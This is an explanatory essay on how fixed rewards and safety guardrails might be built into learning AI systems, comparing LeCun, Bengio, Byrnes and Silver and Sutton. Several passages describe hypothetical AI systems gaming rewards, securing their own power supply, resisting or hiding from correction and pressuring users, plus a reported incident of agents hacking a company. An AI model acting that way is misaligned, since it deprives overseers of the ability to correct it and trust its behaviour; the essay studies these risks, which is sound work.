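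Searching through more plans can lead a robot to underestimate risk by more. Suppose it considers fifty shortcuts, each with a true risk of 0.5, and its forecasts scatter around that figure. It will choose the shortcut with the lowest forecast, which is the one whose risk it has underestimated most. If it examined five thousand shortcuts, the underestimate would probably be larger. LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems to solve, including how to prevent bad plans where the model is uncertain. One answer would be to add a penalty to plans that lead into unfamiliar situations, but the robot would then need a reliable measure of unfamiliarity.

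LeCun favors the design partly because he thinks the alternative is hopeless. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, he argues, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1% and 500 tokens, that probability is below 1%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. The slides also listed mathematics among the things language models are not good for. By October 2026, LeCun was telling an audience in Seoul that AI could already prove theorems, but that robots still struggled with chores ten-year-olds can do without training, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

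The same arithmetic would count against LeCun's own planner, which feeds each predicted state into the next prediction. If every step had a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a 500-step forecast would almost certainly fail. LeCun's design handles this well by replanning after every step or two and by predicting the distant future in fewer, coarser steps. But replanning is a way to recover from errors, which the formula assumes language models cannot do.

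The fixed cost applies to every plan the machine makes, including plans for jobs that nobody foresaw. Engineers can test the guardrail function separately on millions of simulated states, and log the predicted cost of each plan to compare it with what happened. These are good reasons to build a machine this way, but they fall well short of a guarantee. They also don't apply to the quick policy that takes over familiar tasks, because that policy doesn't use the cost.

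LeCun's answer to the alignment problem is more modest than "by construction" suggests. In his slides, he proposes trial and error with systems in sandboxes (closed test environments) and compares writing objectives to making laws. But legislators amend laws after people find loopholes, and courts decide hard cases in the meantime. An immutable guardrail has neither of these remedies until its makers replace it, so they would have to find the important mistakes during testing.

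LeCun applied the same outlook to recent accidents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes for incidents such as one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. A better sandbox might well have stopped them, but the robot on the short route is also doing exactly what its designers asked.

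### Who controls the configurator

An immutable cost can still lose its influence if something else lowers its weight. Lowering the weight on injury from 10 to 5 reduces the short route's cost to 4.5, and the robot takes that route even though its forecast is correct. A weight of zero would leave the guardrail unchanged but without effect.

In his 2022 paper, LeCun warned that letting the configurator modulate the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the basic drives hard to control, including the terms that implement safety guardrails. He therefore suggests that the configurator might only change the weights of the fixed terms, and that designers reserve more flexible adjustments for the critic. But this restriction would not prevent the failure in the route example, which requires only a change of weight.

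Preventing the configurator from changing the guardrail's weight helps, but the choice of route also depends on how large the other costs are relative to the guardrail's. If the configurator multiplies the task cost by ten for an urgent job, the long route costs 50 and the short one 25, so the planner picks the short one. Designers would also need to cap the task cost and whatever the critic adds. Even then, the configurator could weaken the guardrail through perception, which it adjusts to pick out what matters for the task. A robot set up to find a clear path to the sink might represent the floor in detail and the toddler hardly at all, and the guardrail would then score routes as if nobody were in the kitchen.

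The paper doesn't specify who or what should control these settings. The configurator receives input from every other module and breaks complex tasks into subgoals, but the paper leaves open how it could learn to do this. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. *Safety Implications* treats it as the only way people could change the agent's motivations. An owner who controls it can put speed ahead of a child's safety, and so can anyone who gets into the owner's account. If the machine learns to control it, training that rewards finished tasks may favour settings that give safety less weight. In that case a learned component controls the fixed one, and the third premise of the case for the architecture, that the values stay fixed while the learner changes, is true only of the code.

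Training could blur the other boundaries too. The 2022 paper allows the machine to send information about the cost back through perception and the world model for learning as well as planning. If that training changed the world model to lower the cost, the model would favour forecasts in which nobody gets hurt, whether or not they were true. LeCun trains the world model mainly on prediction, which mostly avoids this problem, but an engineer would have to keep the cost out of that training. *Safety Implications* raises a related worry that the world model or the configurator might learn hidden policies of its own, in which case the plans people inspect would no longer explain the machine's behaviour.

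### Whether AI needs goals at all

LeCun thinks that useful AI should have goals and that people will design those goals. Without a cost, his system could predict the outcome of each plan but would have no basis for choosing between plans.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and answers questions with probabilities. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions. In LeCun's terms, it would keep perception and the world model but omit the actor and the cost.

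Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned neuroscientist, reaches a similar position by studying the brain. He thinks the urges that make people dangerous come from older brain structures, which engineers don't need to copy. He is less strict than Bengio, because he expects designers to give machines some goals, though not the drives to survive and reproduce.

Much of this dispute is about whether advice is enough. A predictor could give the family a 50% risk estimate for the short route and leave the decision to them. That would suit a research laboratory or a doctor with time to think. But a robot holding a hot pan can't ask permission for every step, and somebody who wants such a robot will attach a planner to the best predictor available. Bengio's group offers a partial solution, using the predictor to check other people's agents and block any action whose probability of harm is above a limit.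 A limit of 0.05 would block the short route even with the mistaken forecast of 0.1, however much time the route saved. The check would still allow the route if the forecast were 0.01, so it depends on good predictions just as LeCun's guardrail does.

A second disagreement is about whether a machine must act in order to learn. LeCun's 2022 paper lists several ways to gather information, from watching passively to acting on things and seeing what happens, and leaves open how much a machine can learn from each. If watching is enough, Bengio's predictor can become very capable without acting. If the machine has to experiment, something must choose the experiments, and LeCun would include curiosity among the built-in drives for that purpose. Byrnes, in his reply to LeCun, agrees that curiosity may be essential for the AI to work at all. Human scientists could choose the experiments instead, though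 more slowly. Language models have learned a great deal from material that people produced, which favours Bengio's side, but LeCun maintains that these models lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world.

Drives also have drawbacks, even when they look harmless. LeCun suggests that a robot should find a low battery unpleasant. Byrnes points out that if such a robot reasons that people may not recharge it, it has a motive to secure its own power supply and stop anyone from interfering. Pain and curiosity create similar motives. This is *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means, such as gaining power and avoiding shutdown. In his slides, LeCun responds to fears of a takeover by arguing that intelligence doesn't go with a desire to dominate, even in humans, and that people are projecting human nature onto machines. This is a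 fair reply to people who expect machines to inherit such a desire, but it doesn't address Byrnes's argument, which requires only that the robot want to keep its battery charged.

LeCun would also build in empathy and submission to people, but Byrnes doubts that a frozen network trained to score human wellbeing would produce them. Designers can still build in some drives without copying the full set found in animals. A household robot needs the goal of getting the pan to the sink, but it has much less need to feel hungry, since a timer could send it to its charger.

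### AMI Labs and the state of the programme

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to develop world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes a reported seed round of $1 billion, and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) gives the sum as $1.03 billion. According to the encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company will remain a research organisation and is not expected to have a product to sell for about five years. Its first partner is Nabla, a French company that makes AI software for doctors.

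AMI Labs keeps the central idea of the 2022 paper. On its website, the company promises systems that predict the consequences of their actions in an abstract representation and plan "subject to safety guardrails". The intended uses include robotics, healthcare and the control of industrial processes. The site does not name a system that does this, give a formula for a guardrail, or explain who could change one.

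Most of the published research is about the world model. LeCun's 2024 slides report good results in recognising images and actions in video, but the planning work they mention was still limited to toy problems. In June 2026 Tech Times reported on new preprints from LeCun's circle, which gave the JEPA training target mathematical support but showed that current models remain brittle. In a planner that relies on predicted risk, brittleness affects safety as well as performance.

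A study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October 2026 was more encouraging. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that they found a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Better representations could make forecasts of injury more accurate, but the finding does not show whether a guardrail can use them.

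In Seoul that month, LeCun said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks of autonomous agents. Yet by early December 2026, neither he nor AMI Labs appears to have published a system with a working safety cost of the kind his slides describe. Robots and vehicles have long used planners that penalise collisions, and these penalties can work well because engineers can define a collision as two shapes overlapping. LeCun's guardrail has the harder task of scoring harm to people in a representation that the machine has learned.

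## A fixed reward that trains the learner

LeCun's guardrail has to score events that haven't happened yet, in a representation the machine developed for itself. Scoring is easier with a fixed reward that trains the learner, the arrangement Byrnes emphasises, because the events being scored have just happened. But the learner then applies the preferences it has acquired to situations its designers never saw.

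### From a thought to a preference

In Byrnes's model, a decision starts with a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an idea of what to do next. Suppose a man thinks of eating candy. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of Thought Assessors, the learned circuits that connect ideas to drives, each predict something from this thought. One predicts a sweet taste, and others might predict pain or a burst of stress hormone. Together the predictions form a scorecard that the Steering Subsystem can use, even though it has no concept of candy.

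The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information, such as how hungry the man is, and gives the thought an overall rating that Byrnes calls *valence*. A thought with a good rating stays and begins to control the muscles, while one with a bad rating disappears and the brain tries another. If the man does eat the candy, signals from the Steering Subsystem show the assessors what they should have predicted, and they adjust. The part of the brain that produces thoughts also learns to produce highly rated ones more often.

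One assessor predicts valence, which makes it the brain's version of a critic. The Steering Subsystem can accept this guess or overrule it. In an experiment Byrnes uses as an example, rats had learned to dread a signal that came before a mouthful of very salty water. When the researchers made the rats short of salt, they went eagerly towards the signal. The learned guess was still that something bad was coming, but the Steering Subsystem overruled it because it also had a prediction of salt, which the body needed.

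### The temporal-difference error

Byrnes says that the circuit behind these long-range guesses closely resembles *temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, introduces the method with a drive home from work. The driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes is still stuck in traffic and expects another 25. The driver can conclude that 30 minutes was too low before reaching home. Temporal-difference learning likewise moves each estimate towards the one that follows it.

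The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the system was in, s′ is the state it moved to, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are its learned estimates of all the reward still to come from s and s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The error δ is positive when things go better than the system expected. The system updates V(s) by adding αδ, where α is the learning rate.

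Suppose the kitchen robot moves from the stove to a clear spot halfway to the sink. The expected future reward is V(s) = 2.5 at the stove and V(s′) = 2 at the new spot. The steering module gives a reward of r = 1 for the step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of the new state is 1.8, so δ = 1 + 1.8 − 2.5 = 0.3. A learning rate of 0.1 raises V(s) by 0.03, to 2.53. If the step kept giving the same reward and V(s′) stayed at 2, V(s) would approach 2.8, reaching about 2.76 after twenty updates.

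Of the 2.8 in that calculation, only 1 came from the fixed module. The other 1.8 was the learner's own estimate of the value of what would happen next. Value can therefore spread backwards to states that produce no reward themselves. If picking up an oven glove usually leads to a safe delivery, the robot will come to value picking up the glove. When it compares plans it has never tried, it has to rely on V, because the module hasn't yet rewarded them.

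### One reward, several possible goals

Byrnes gives a human example of the gap between reward and value. An addictive drug would feel very good, so the brain's reward function would favour taking it. Many people still refuse the first dose because their learned values include not wanting to become addicted. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is admirable from the person's point of view, but a machine that did the same would be changing the reward function its engineer wrote.

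The same gap appears in much simpler systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a video game in which an agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level. The designers had specified the reward correctly, but the agent learned to go to the end of the level and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

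A wrong goal can be hard to tell from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this with a simulated mouse that gets a reward for finding cheese. It adds a second score, which training never uses, for reaching the corner where the cheese usually is. When the cheese was elsewhere, policies that did badly at finding it tended to do well on the corner score, so they could still find their way around but went to the wrong place.

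*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general condition for this to happen. Training is *ambiguous* between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same behaviours are best for both. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. More training of the same kind can't determine which goal the agent learns, because the rewards don't distinguish between them. That depends on other factors, such as which goal is easier for the network to learn or which it encountered first.

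Designers would benefit from knowing in advance which goal an agent will pursue in an unfamiliar environment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to predict this from the agent's training history. The study trained agents to seek one object, or first one object and then another. It then put them in unfamiliar environments with two objects and counted how often they chose each.

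Designers can also remove the ambiguity by moving the coin. The mouse study tests a version of this remedy that concentrates training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This seems sensible when designers can create situations that separate the goals and can tolerate a few failures. In the kitchen example, they could replace the toddler with a dummy. But Byrnes points out that for some plans, such as a machine copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function, even one failure may be unacceptable. The reward would correct V only after the plan had succeeded.

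### Means that become ends

Temporal-difference learning is designed to assign value to the means of getting a reward, and this usually does little harm. If using an oven glove, for example, stopped leading to any reward, its value would fall by a tenth on each try at a learning rate of 0.1, and would halve in about seven tries. The harm lasts longer if the reward function itself rewards the means, because the agent keeps getting the reward it predicts and the value doesn't fall.

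*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad this can get in a world with only three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it receives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay put or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving. If ε is 0.01 and M is 1,000, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 999, or about 9.8 per step.

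Suppose the reward used in training is wrong only in the instrumental state, where it gives M/20, here 50. An agent that maximises this faulty reward stays in that state, because staying gives 50 per step and going round the cycle gives only about 10.3. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world.

The theorem covers any training reward that mixes the true reward r with V*, the value of each state under the best policy. Apart from changes of scale or an added constant, the mixture is

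(1 − β)r + βV*

where β is the share of value in it. Choose any minimum share above zero, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best for the mixed reward has a true average of −1.

The proof applies only to this three-state example, and the fault is in the reward, so it doesn't show that a correct reward would go wrong. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever large rewards are hard to reach repeatedly and useful but unrewarding steps are easy to repeat. They cite an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. It had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung.

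Faults of this kind are easy to introduce. Engineers often add bonuses for progress so that an agent learns faster. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it rode in circles. A standard fix is to subtract as much reward for moving away as the agent gets for moving closer, so that riding in a circle yields no net reward.

A less obvious problem with learning the reward from people's choices is that people may choose a step for what it leads to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she likes the taste. The paper proves that such choices can completely mislead a common learning method. Even with unlimited data, the method recovers V* plus a constant, which is the mixture with β = 1. A company that froze a reward learned this way would make the mistake permanent.

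Drives copied from animals, such as those for food and play, already make an AI pursue means as ends. LeCun's cost for a low battery does the same, since people want a charged robot only for the work it can do.

### Reward function design

Byrnes (2025) argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers badly neglect the choice of reward. The reward function is a tiny part of the code but has a large effect. If engineers swapped the rewards for winning and losing, a program that learns Othello would become very good at losing. Yet by his estimate, a 300-page textbook has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest covers how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from rewards far more than they study the circuits that produce them.

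*Reward Function Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey chapter, independently supports part of this, agreeing that mainstream research has treated the reward signal as given. But the chapter also reviews past work on the subject, and Booth, Knox and colleagues warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that engineers who adjust a reward until the agent performs well can overfit it. So a small field exists, but much of it is about getting an agent to do a given task. Byrnes is asking which reward would make a very capable machine care about people for their own sake, and he thinks hardly anyone works on that.

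Byrnes's simplest example of the difficulty is a penalty for lying. In code, this is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because it can apply only when something detects the lie. He calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and what follows. In a companion post, *Reward function design*, he argues that such rewards will eventually produce machines that behave well only while someone can catch them. The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the learner is thinking, as in the candy example. Curiosity rewards already work partly like this, and Byrnes believes human social drives do too. To build such a reward for honesty, designers would need a module that can detect when a thought is about deceiving someone.

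One commenter recommended some existing proposals for goals that would let people shut a machine down. Byrnes replied that most such work describes what a machine should want in ordinary language or idealised mathematics, whereas a reward function has to be a program that runs. If someone could write the right motivation as exact code, he said, they might as well drop the reinforcement learning and put the code straight into the planner. LeCun's design does this, so both designs require someone to write the right motivation as code.

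Perhaps no single number is safe for a powerful system to maximise. Any number leaves something out, and a strong optimiser will sacrifice whatever is left out to raise the number slightly. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously, and has invited people to write down a reward for human well-being so that he can explain how a machine would exploit it. He still thinks a good reward function probably exists, given the human example. But humans are less powerful than the machines he worries about, so their example can't fully answer the objection.

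A numeric reward can also fail to express what designers want. For example, a reward that depends only on the current position and move can't express the rule "choose any direction, then keep to it" if every direction is equally good. Going north and going west would each have to be best from every position, so a path that alternates between them would also be best. Designers can fix this case by including the previous move in the state, but they have to notice the problem first.

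A later commenter on *Reward function design* proposes making an agent risk-averse by passing its existing reward w through a formula, in its standard form u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw). With a = 1, a certain reward of 5 is worth 0.993, while an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only 0.5, so the agent would turn down the gamble. It would also gain almost nothing by pushing its reward from 5 to 100. This might well discourage a risky grab for power. But the formula doesn't improve what w measures, and a cautious agent could still seize control of its power supply if that made its reward more certain.

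Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory challenges an assumption behind many of these worries, that training produces an agent that tries to maximise its reward. In their account, a reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to it, which produces a collection of partial values, or shards, that become active in different situations. A child who gets sweets for visiting a grandparent may come to want sweets or to love the grandparent. In his 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner blames the assumption for thousands of hours he spent on theorems about power-seeking.

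The temporal-difference rule fits this view fairly well, because r changes the learner's estimates and nothing in the formula makes the agent want r as such. If shard theorists are right, a flawed reward need not be disastrous, because the learner may never try to exploit the flaw. By the same reasoning, a good reward gives less assurance that the learner will pursue what it rewards.

Byrnes accepts that reward and goals differ, as his drug example shows, but he is less optimistic about what happens when learning continues. The more closely an agent's desires fit the reward function, the more they also fit its errors, which the agent can then exploit. Switching learning off early would prevent this. With α at zero, the V(s) of 2.5 in the kitchen would stay at 2.5. But Byrnes thinks stopping all learning is too crude, because it would leave the agent with whatever desires it had by then and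 no way to correct them when it met something new.

### The "Era of Experience" exchange

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Sutton and David Silver, who played a leading part in DeepMind's game-playing systems, propose a reward that people could keep correcting. They argue that AI trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know, and that an expert who rates an agent's advice in advance will mark down good ideas the expert doesn't understand. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure results. For example, an assistant could learn from whether a person liked the cake instead of from an expert's rating of the recipe.

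Rewarding a single measurement wouldn't make an assistant do whatever its user wants, so the design adds a second level, a neural network that chooses which measurements to reward and how much each should count. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user then complains of exhaustion, it can give steps less weight. The network learns from the user's satisfaction, and the agent below it learns from the measurements. This is nearly the opposite of LeCun's immutable cost, because the reward keeps changing and only the aim of satisfying the user stays fixed.

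Silver and Sutton count this flexibility as a safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. In their design, signs that people were worried would change the machine's reward before that happened. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody exploits them. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

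Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience. In his reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he accuses them of not thinking hard about what their agents would want. A machine rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for user satisfaction could pressure the user into reporting it. As he understands the two-level system, it might choose among mixtures of 100 measurements. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit" because a clever way of choosing doesn't help if every choice is dangerous.

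Byrnes accepts that correction works today. Engineers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. In the comments, a reader suggested that companies may have to solve reward gaming anyway to get extremely capable systems, and Byrnes expected them to fix the dishonesty of early-2025 models this way. But he argues that the method depends on the machine letting people correct it. A machine that plans well enough will treat a coming change to its reward as an obstacle, and may hide the behaviour that would prompt the change.

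Safety therefore depends largely on whether people notice a bad goal before the machine can protect it. A user would probably spot a fitness coach's mistakes within weeks and could switch it off. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene with more ambitious agents, such as those that pursue scientific goals for years. Byrnes gives examples, not a proof, to support his claim that every mixture is dangerous, but the preprint doesn't offer a mixture that would be safe in a very capable agent. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

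Byrnes attributes the difference between today's language models and these agents partly to the form of the reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that such failures will return because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. A commenter on his call for a new field thinks the difference is smaller, because companies already produce the training signal by having another language model interpret written principles. Such a model could judge "improve my fitness" far more sensibly than a step counter could, though it is also a learned system that an agent might fool.

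Silver has since begun to build systems along these lines. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver was founding a company called Ineffable Intelligence. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in the company, says it aims to build agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. By September the company had six more cofounders, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*.

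Shorter-term goals would avoid some of the danger. An assistant rewarded only for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to gather money or resist a change planned for next week. Some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have studied a method called MONA, which discourages long-term strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes thinks MONA would limit a machine too much, because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that general intelligence probably needs long-term goals. MONA tries to prevent the same strategies that Silver and Sutton hope an agent will discover.

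## How a fixed module recognises learned concepts

Every design described so far depends on the fixed module detecting the right things. Crude detectors for heat and screaming may be enough for the kitchen robot's harm module, but no such detector exists for deception. The learner may come to understand deception very well, but the designers write the module before the learner has learned anything.

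### A rule written before the concepts exist

Suppose the robot's current thought is a list of a million numbers, each giving the activity of one unit in the network. The designers want to subtract 10 from the reward whenever the robot thinks about deceiving a member of the family. To code this, they need to know which numbers represent deception, but that depends on training, which hasn't started. A second robot with different random starting weights would probably store the concept in different units, and it wouldn't be labelled in either robot.

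How a fixed module can recognise learned concepts is a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes a person's knowledge as a huge set of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". A combination of these entries might represent the news that Jun says Xiu finds you cute. Hearing this immediately affects your innate social drives, although the circuits behind those drives have no entry for Jun, Xiu or cuteness.

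*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) rejects two easy answers. One is that the genome wires the right neurons to the right drive, which it can't do for the same reason that it can't pick out cells in the visual cortex. The other is that a learning algorithm finds the connection, which doesn't explain where the algorithm gets the signal that shows when it is right. Byrnes admits that a critic could take the problem as a reason to reject his whole account of the cortex. He doesn't reject it, but even if the critic were right about brains, engineers who train a network from random weights would still face the problem.

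### How a Thought Assessor learns

Byrnes's solution is the Thought Assessor from the candy example, which he also calls a short-term predictor. The steering module has a set of wires with fixed meanings, such as "about to flinch", and a circuit at the other end of each wire learns which thoughts go with that signal. The steering module therefore doesn't have to find the concept itself.

Each assessor has a large number of the learner's units as inputs and a single output. In the simplest version, the output is a weighted sum:

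p = w[1]x[1] + … + w[n]x[n]

Here p is the assessor's prediction. A moment later the steering module produces its actual signal, g, and each weight changes by α(g − p)x[i], where α is again the learning rate. If a unit was silent (x[i] = 0), its weight doesn't change.

An assessor might, for example, predict laughter in a small child. An uncle visits in the rain and tickles the child, who laughs, so g = 1. The weights for "uncle" and "rain" both start at 0, and with α = 0.2 both rise to 0.2. The next day it rains, but the uncle is away and the child doesn't laugh. The assessor had predicted 0.2, so the weight for "rain" drops to 0.16. On a dry day the uncle returns, the child laughs again, and the weight for "uncle" rises to 0.36. If this pattern continues, "uncle" approaches 1 and "rain" approaches 0. The assessor has pruned the input that didn't help it predict laughter and kept "uncle",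 without being told what an uncle is.

The steering module can then act on the prediction alone, which Byrnes calls deferring to the predictor. The child starts laughing when the uncle walks in, before any tickling, and an adult tenses when told there is a spider behind the chair. While the module defers, it uses the prediction as the correct answer, so the error is zero and a mistaken association can persist. The association changes only when the module overrules the prediction with its own evidence.

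Byrnes's sketch of a child's fear of strangers includes both stages. Detectors in the brainstem register an unfamiliar adult, and because no assessor predicts comfort, the child reacts with fear, the innate default. The assessors then learn to predict fear of this person. But if the stranger stays for an hour, brings a toy and does nothing alarming, the brainstem's fear response subsides and the assessors learn to predict calm instead. Seeing this person now calms the child, although the innate rule about adults hasn't changed.

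What an assessor learns also depends on what the learner is thinking about when the signal arrives. If someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the wall, a simple assessor would connect the alarm to her. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider and letting the assessor learn only while the person is attending to what they see. One objection is that this is still not selective enough. If the spider lands on an exercise bike, attention will include the bike, yet people don't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that the assessor learns something about the bike, but thinks a single incident would leave too weak an association to notice, and that later encounters with bikes without spiders would erase it. This is plausible for bikes. The designers of a machine that learns this way would have to control its attention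 as well as the training signal.

Byrnes uses the timing of learning to explain why a gosling might follow a person. In his account, between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the bird's midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like, including boots and boxes, and trains an assessor on whatever the bird is looking at. The learning rate then drops permanently to zero. This leaves the bird with a precise detector for one object, which may be its mother or a boot. Byrnes says he hasn't read the research on imprinting deeply enough to know if this is correct, and offers it mainly as practice in thinking about such circuits.

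### From tickling to jokes

Laughter is one of Byrnes's most developed examples. *A Theory of Laughter* (Byrnes, 2023) adopts the old idea that laughing is a play signal, like a dog's play bow. Play is practice for dangerous situations, and the signal keeps a mock fight from turning into a real one. Byrnes proposes that the hypothalamus and brainstem trigger laughter when they receive some evidence that the stakes are high and also stronger evidence that they are low.

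Tickling fits this rule with very little learning. A touch on the neck sets off the startle response, while the company of a trusted person signals safety. The same touch from an attacker would produce screams instead. People can't tickle themselves because their own movements don't startle them. Rats whose cortex has been removed still play much like other rats, so the basic machinery for play seems to lie lower in the brain.

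Words can also cause alarm once the assessors have learned what they mean. An awkward topic can raise someone's heart rate, just as a swarm of bees can. Byrnes thinks most laughter in conversation comes from small alarms of this kind, such as confusion, embarrassment or a broken taboo, in company that feels safe. Robert Provine, who studied laughter in public places, found that only 10% to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh were even remotely funny. A typical remark was "I'll see you guys later!" A circuit that responded to the concept of a joke would therefore miss most of what people laugh at.

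Jokes need two thoughts in quick succession. In Byrnes's example, a hunter phones the emergency services because his friend has collapsed and seems to be dead. The operator tells him to make sure, and he shoots the friend. "Make sure he's dead" means "check" in an emergency, which is an alarming thought, and "finish the job" in hunting, which is routine when the target is a deer. Thoughts can switch several times a second, but Byrnes estimates that bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the alarm from one reading overlaps with the calm of the other. By this account, an adult hearing a joke laughs by the same innate rule as a tickled baby, and only the thoughts that feed into the rule differ.

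The evidence for the circuit itself is weaker. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that researchers got rats comfortable with a human playmate, tickled them, and recorded their squeaks and brain activity. They found that the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain structure, was essential for play and laughter. Marblestone's *Asterisk* essay says that tickling experiments have found the circuits Byrnes predicted, but Byrnes claims less. He treats the periaqueductal gray as a starting point for tracing connections, and says he has failed to identify the neurons that would weigh danger against safety. One candidate is a small nucleus in the hypothalamus. Destroying it cut rats' laughter more than tenfold, but Byrnes thinks it more likely controls defensive behaviour, and that the damage may have spread to neighbouring areas.

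Byrnes also concedes that his rule is hard to refute, since he can attribute a counterexample to mood or to the vagueness of "high-stakes". But he has revised it at least once. The first version required a social situation, and he dropped that requirement after a test reader with autism said it didn't match their experience.

A fixed rule can respond to learned concepts and still be a bad rule. Byrnes remarks that an AI with a perfect copy of the laughter circuit might laugh while murdering everyone.

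### A program that learned hands and gaze

Software has already used a crude innate signal to learn a more abstract concept, though only in vision. *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, from the Weizmann Institute, describes a model that Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and their colleague Dorfman published in 2012. The model learns from ordinary videos, without human labels, to recognise hands and then to detect where people are looking. Both tasks are hard for a computer because hands constantly change shape and the cues for gaze are small.

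The model starts with a detector for *mover events*, in which something moving touches an object at rest and makes it move. In videos of people, the mover is usually a hand. The model uses the image at that spot as an example of a hand, and over many events it learns what hands look like and where they tend to appear relative to the rest of the body. It can then find hands in still pictures.

The second stage relies on people's tendency to look at an object as they reach for it. At the start of each mover event, the model pairs an image of the person's face with the direction from the face to the point of contact. It uses these pairs to learn to estimate gaze from a face alone. The researchers tested it on 700 images of eight people, always excluding the person being tested from the training data, according to slides from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM). According to the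 Weizmann page, accuracy on new people approached that of adult humans under similar conditions.

This result is good evidence that the method can work, but according to the slides, the model mainly learned the direction of the head. The researchers also gave it a ready-made face detector, on the assumption that babies have one before they learn about gaze. Babies prefer face-like dot patterns to upside-down ones very early, but *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that researchers still argue over whether this preference is innate, and that others have questioned the methods behind a report of it in fetuses.

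A later study used the model to explain what happens when the input is missing at the right age. In *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022) tested Ethiopian children who had been nearly blind from cataracts since infancy and had surgery at an average age of about 11. A face on a screen turned its head or eyes to one side, and then a balloon appeared that the child had to touch. The late-treated children were 60 milliseconds faster when the head pointed to the correct side than when it pointed to the wrong one, an effect at least as large as in children with normal sight. When only the eyes moved, the difference was 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 52 for children with normal sight looking at blurred images. Seven of the ten children who took a further test couldn't reliably point out which balloon the eyes were looking at, although they could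 see the pupils well enough.

Zohary and colleagues explain this with the mover model. Before surgery the children could see blurred heads turning towards moving objects, and simulations showed that this is enough to learn head direction. They couldn't see pupils, so they couldn't learn eye direction. By the time surgery let them see pupils, the internal teacher seems to have stopped working. The samples are small, and attention may be part of the problem, since the children also spent less time looking at eyes. Either way, a correct innate signal and a capable learner weren't enough, because the two had to work together at the right time.

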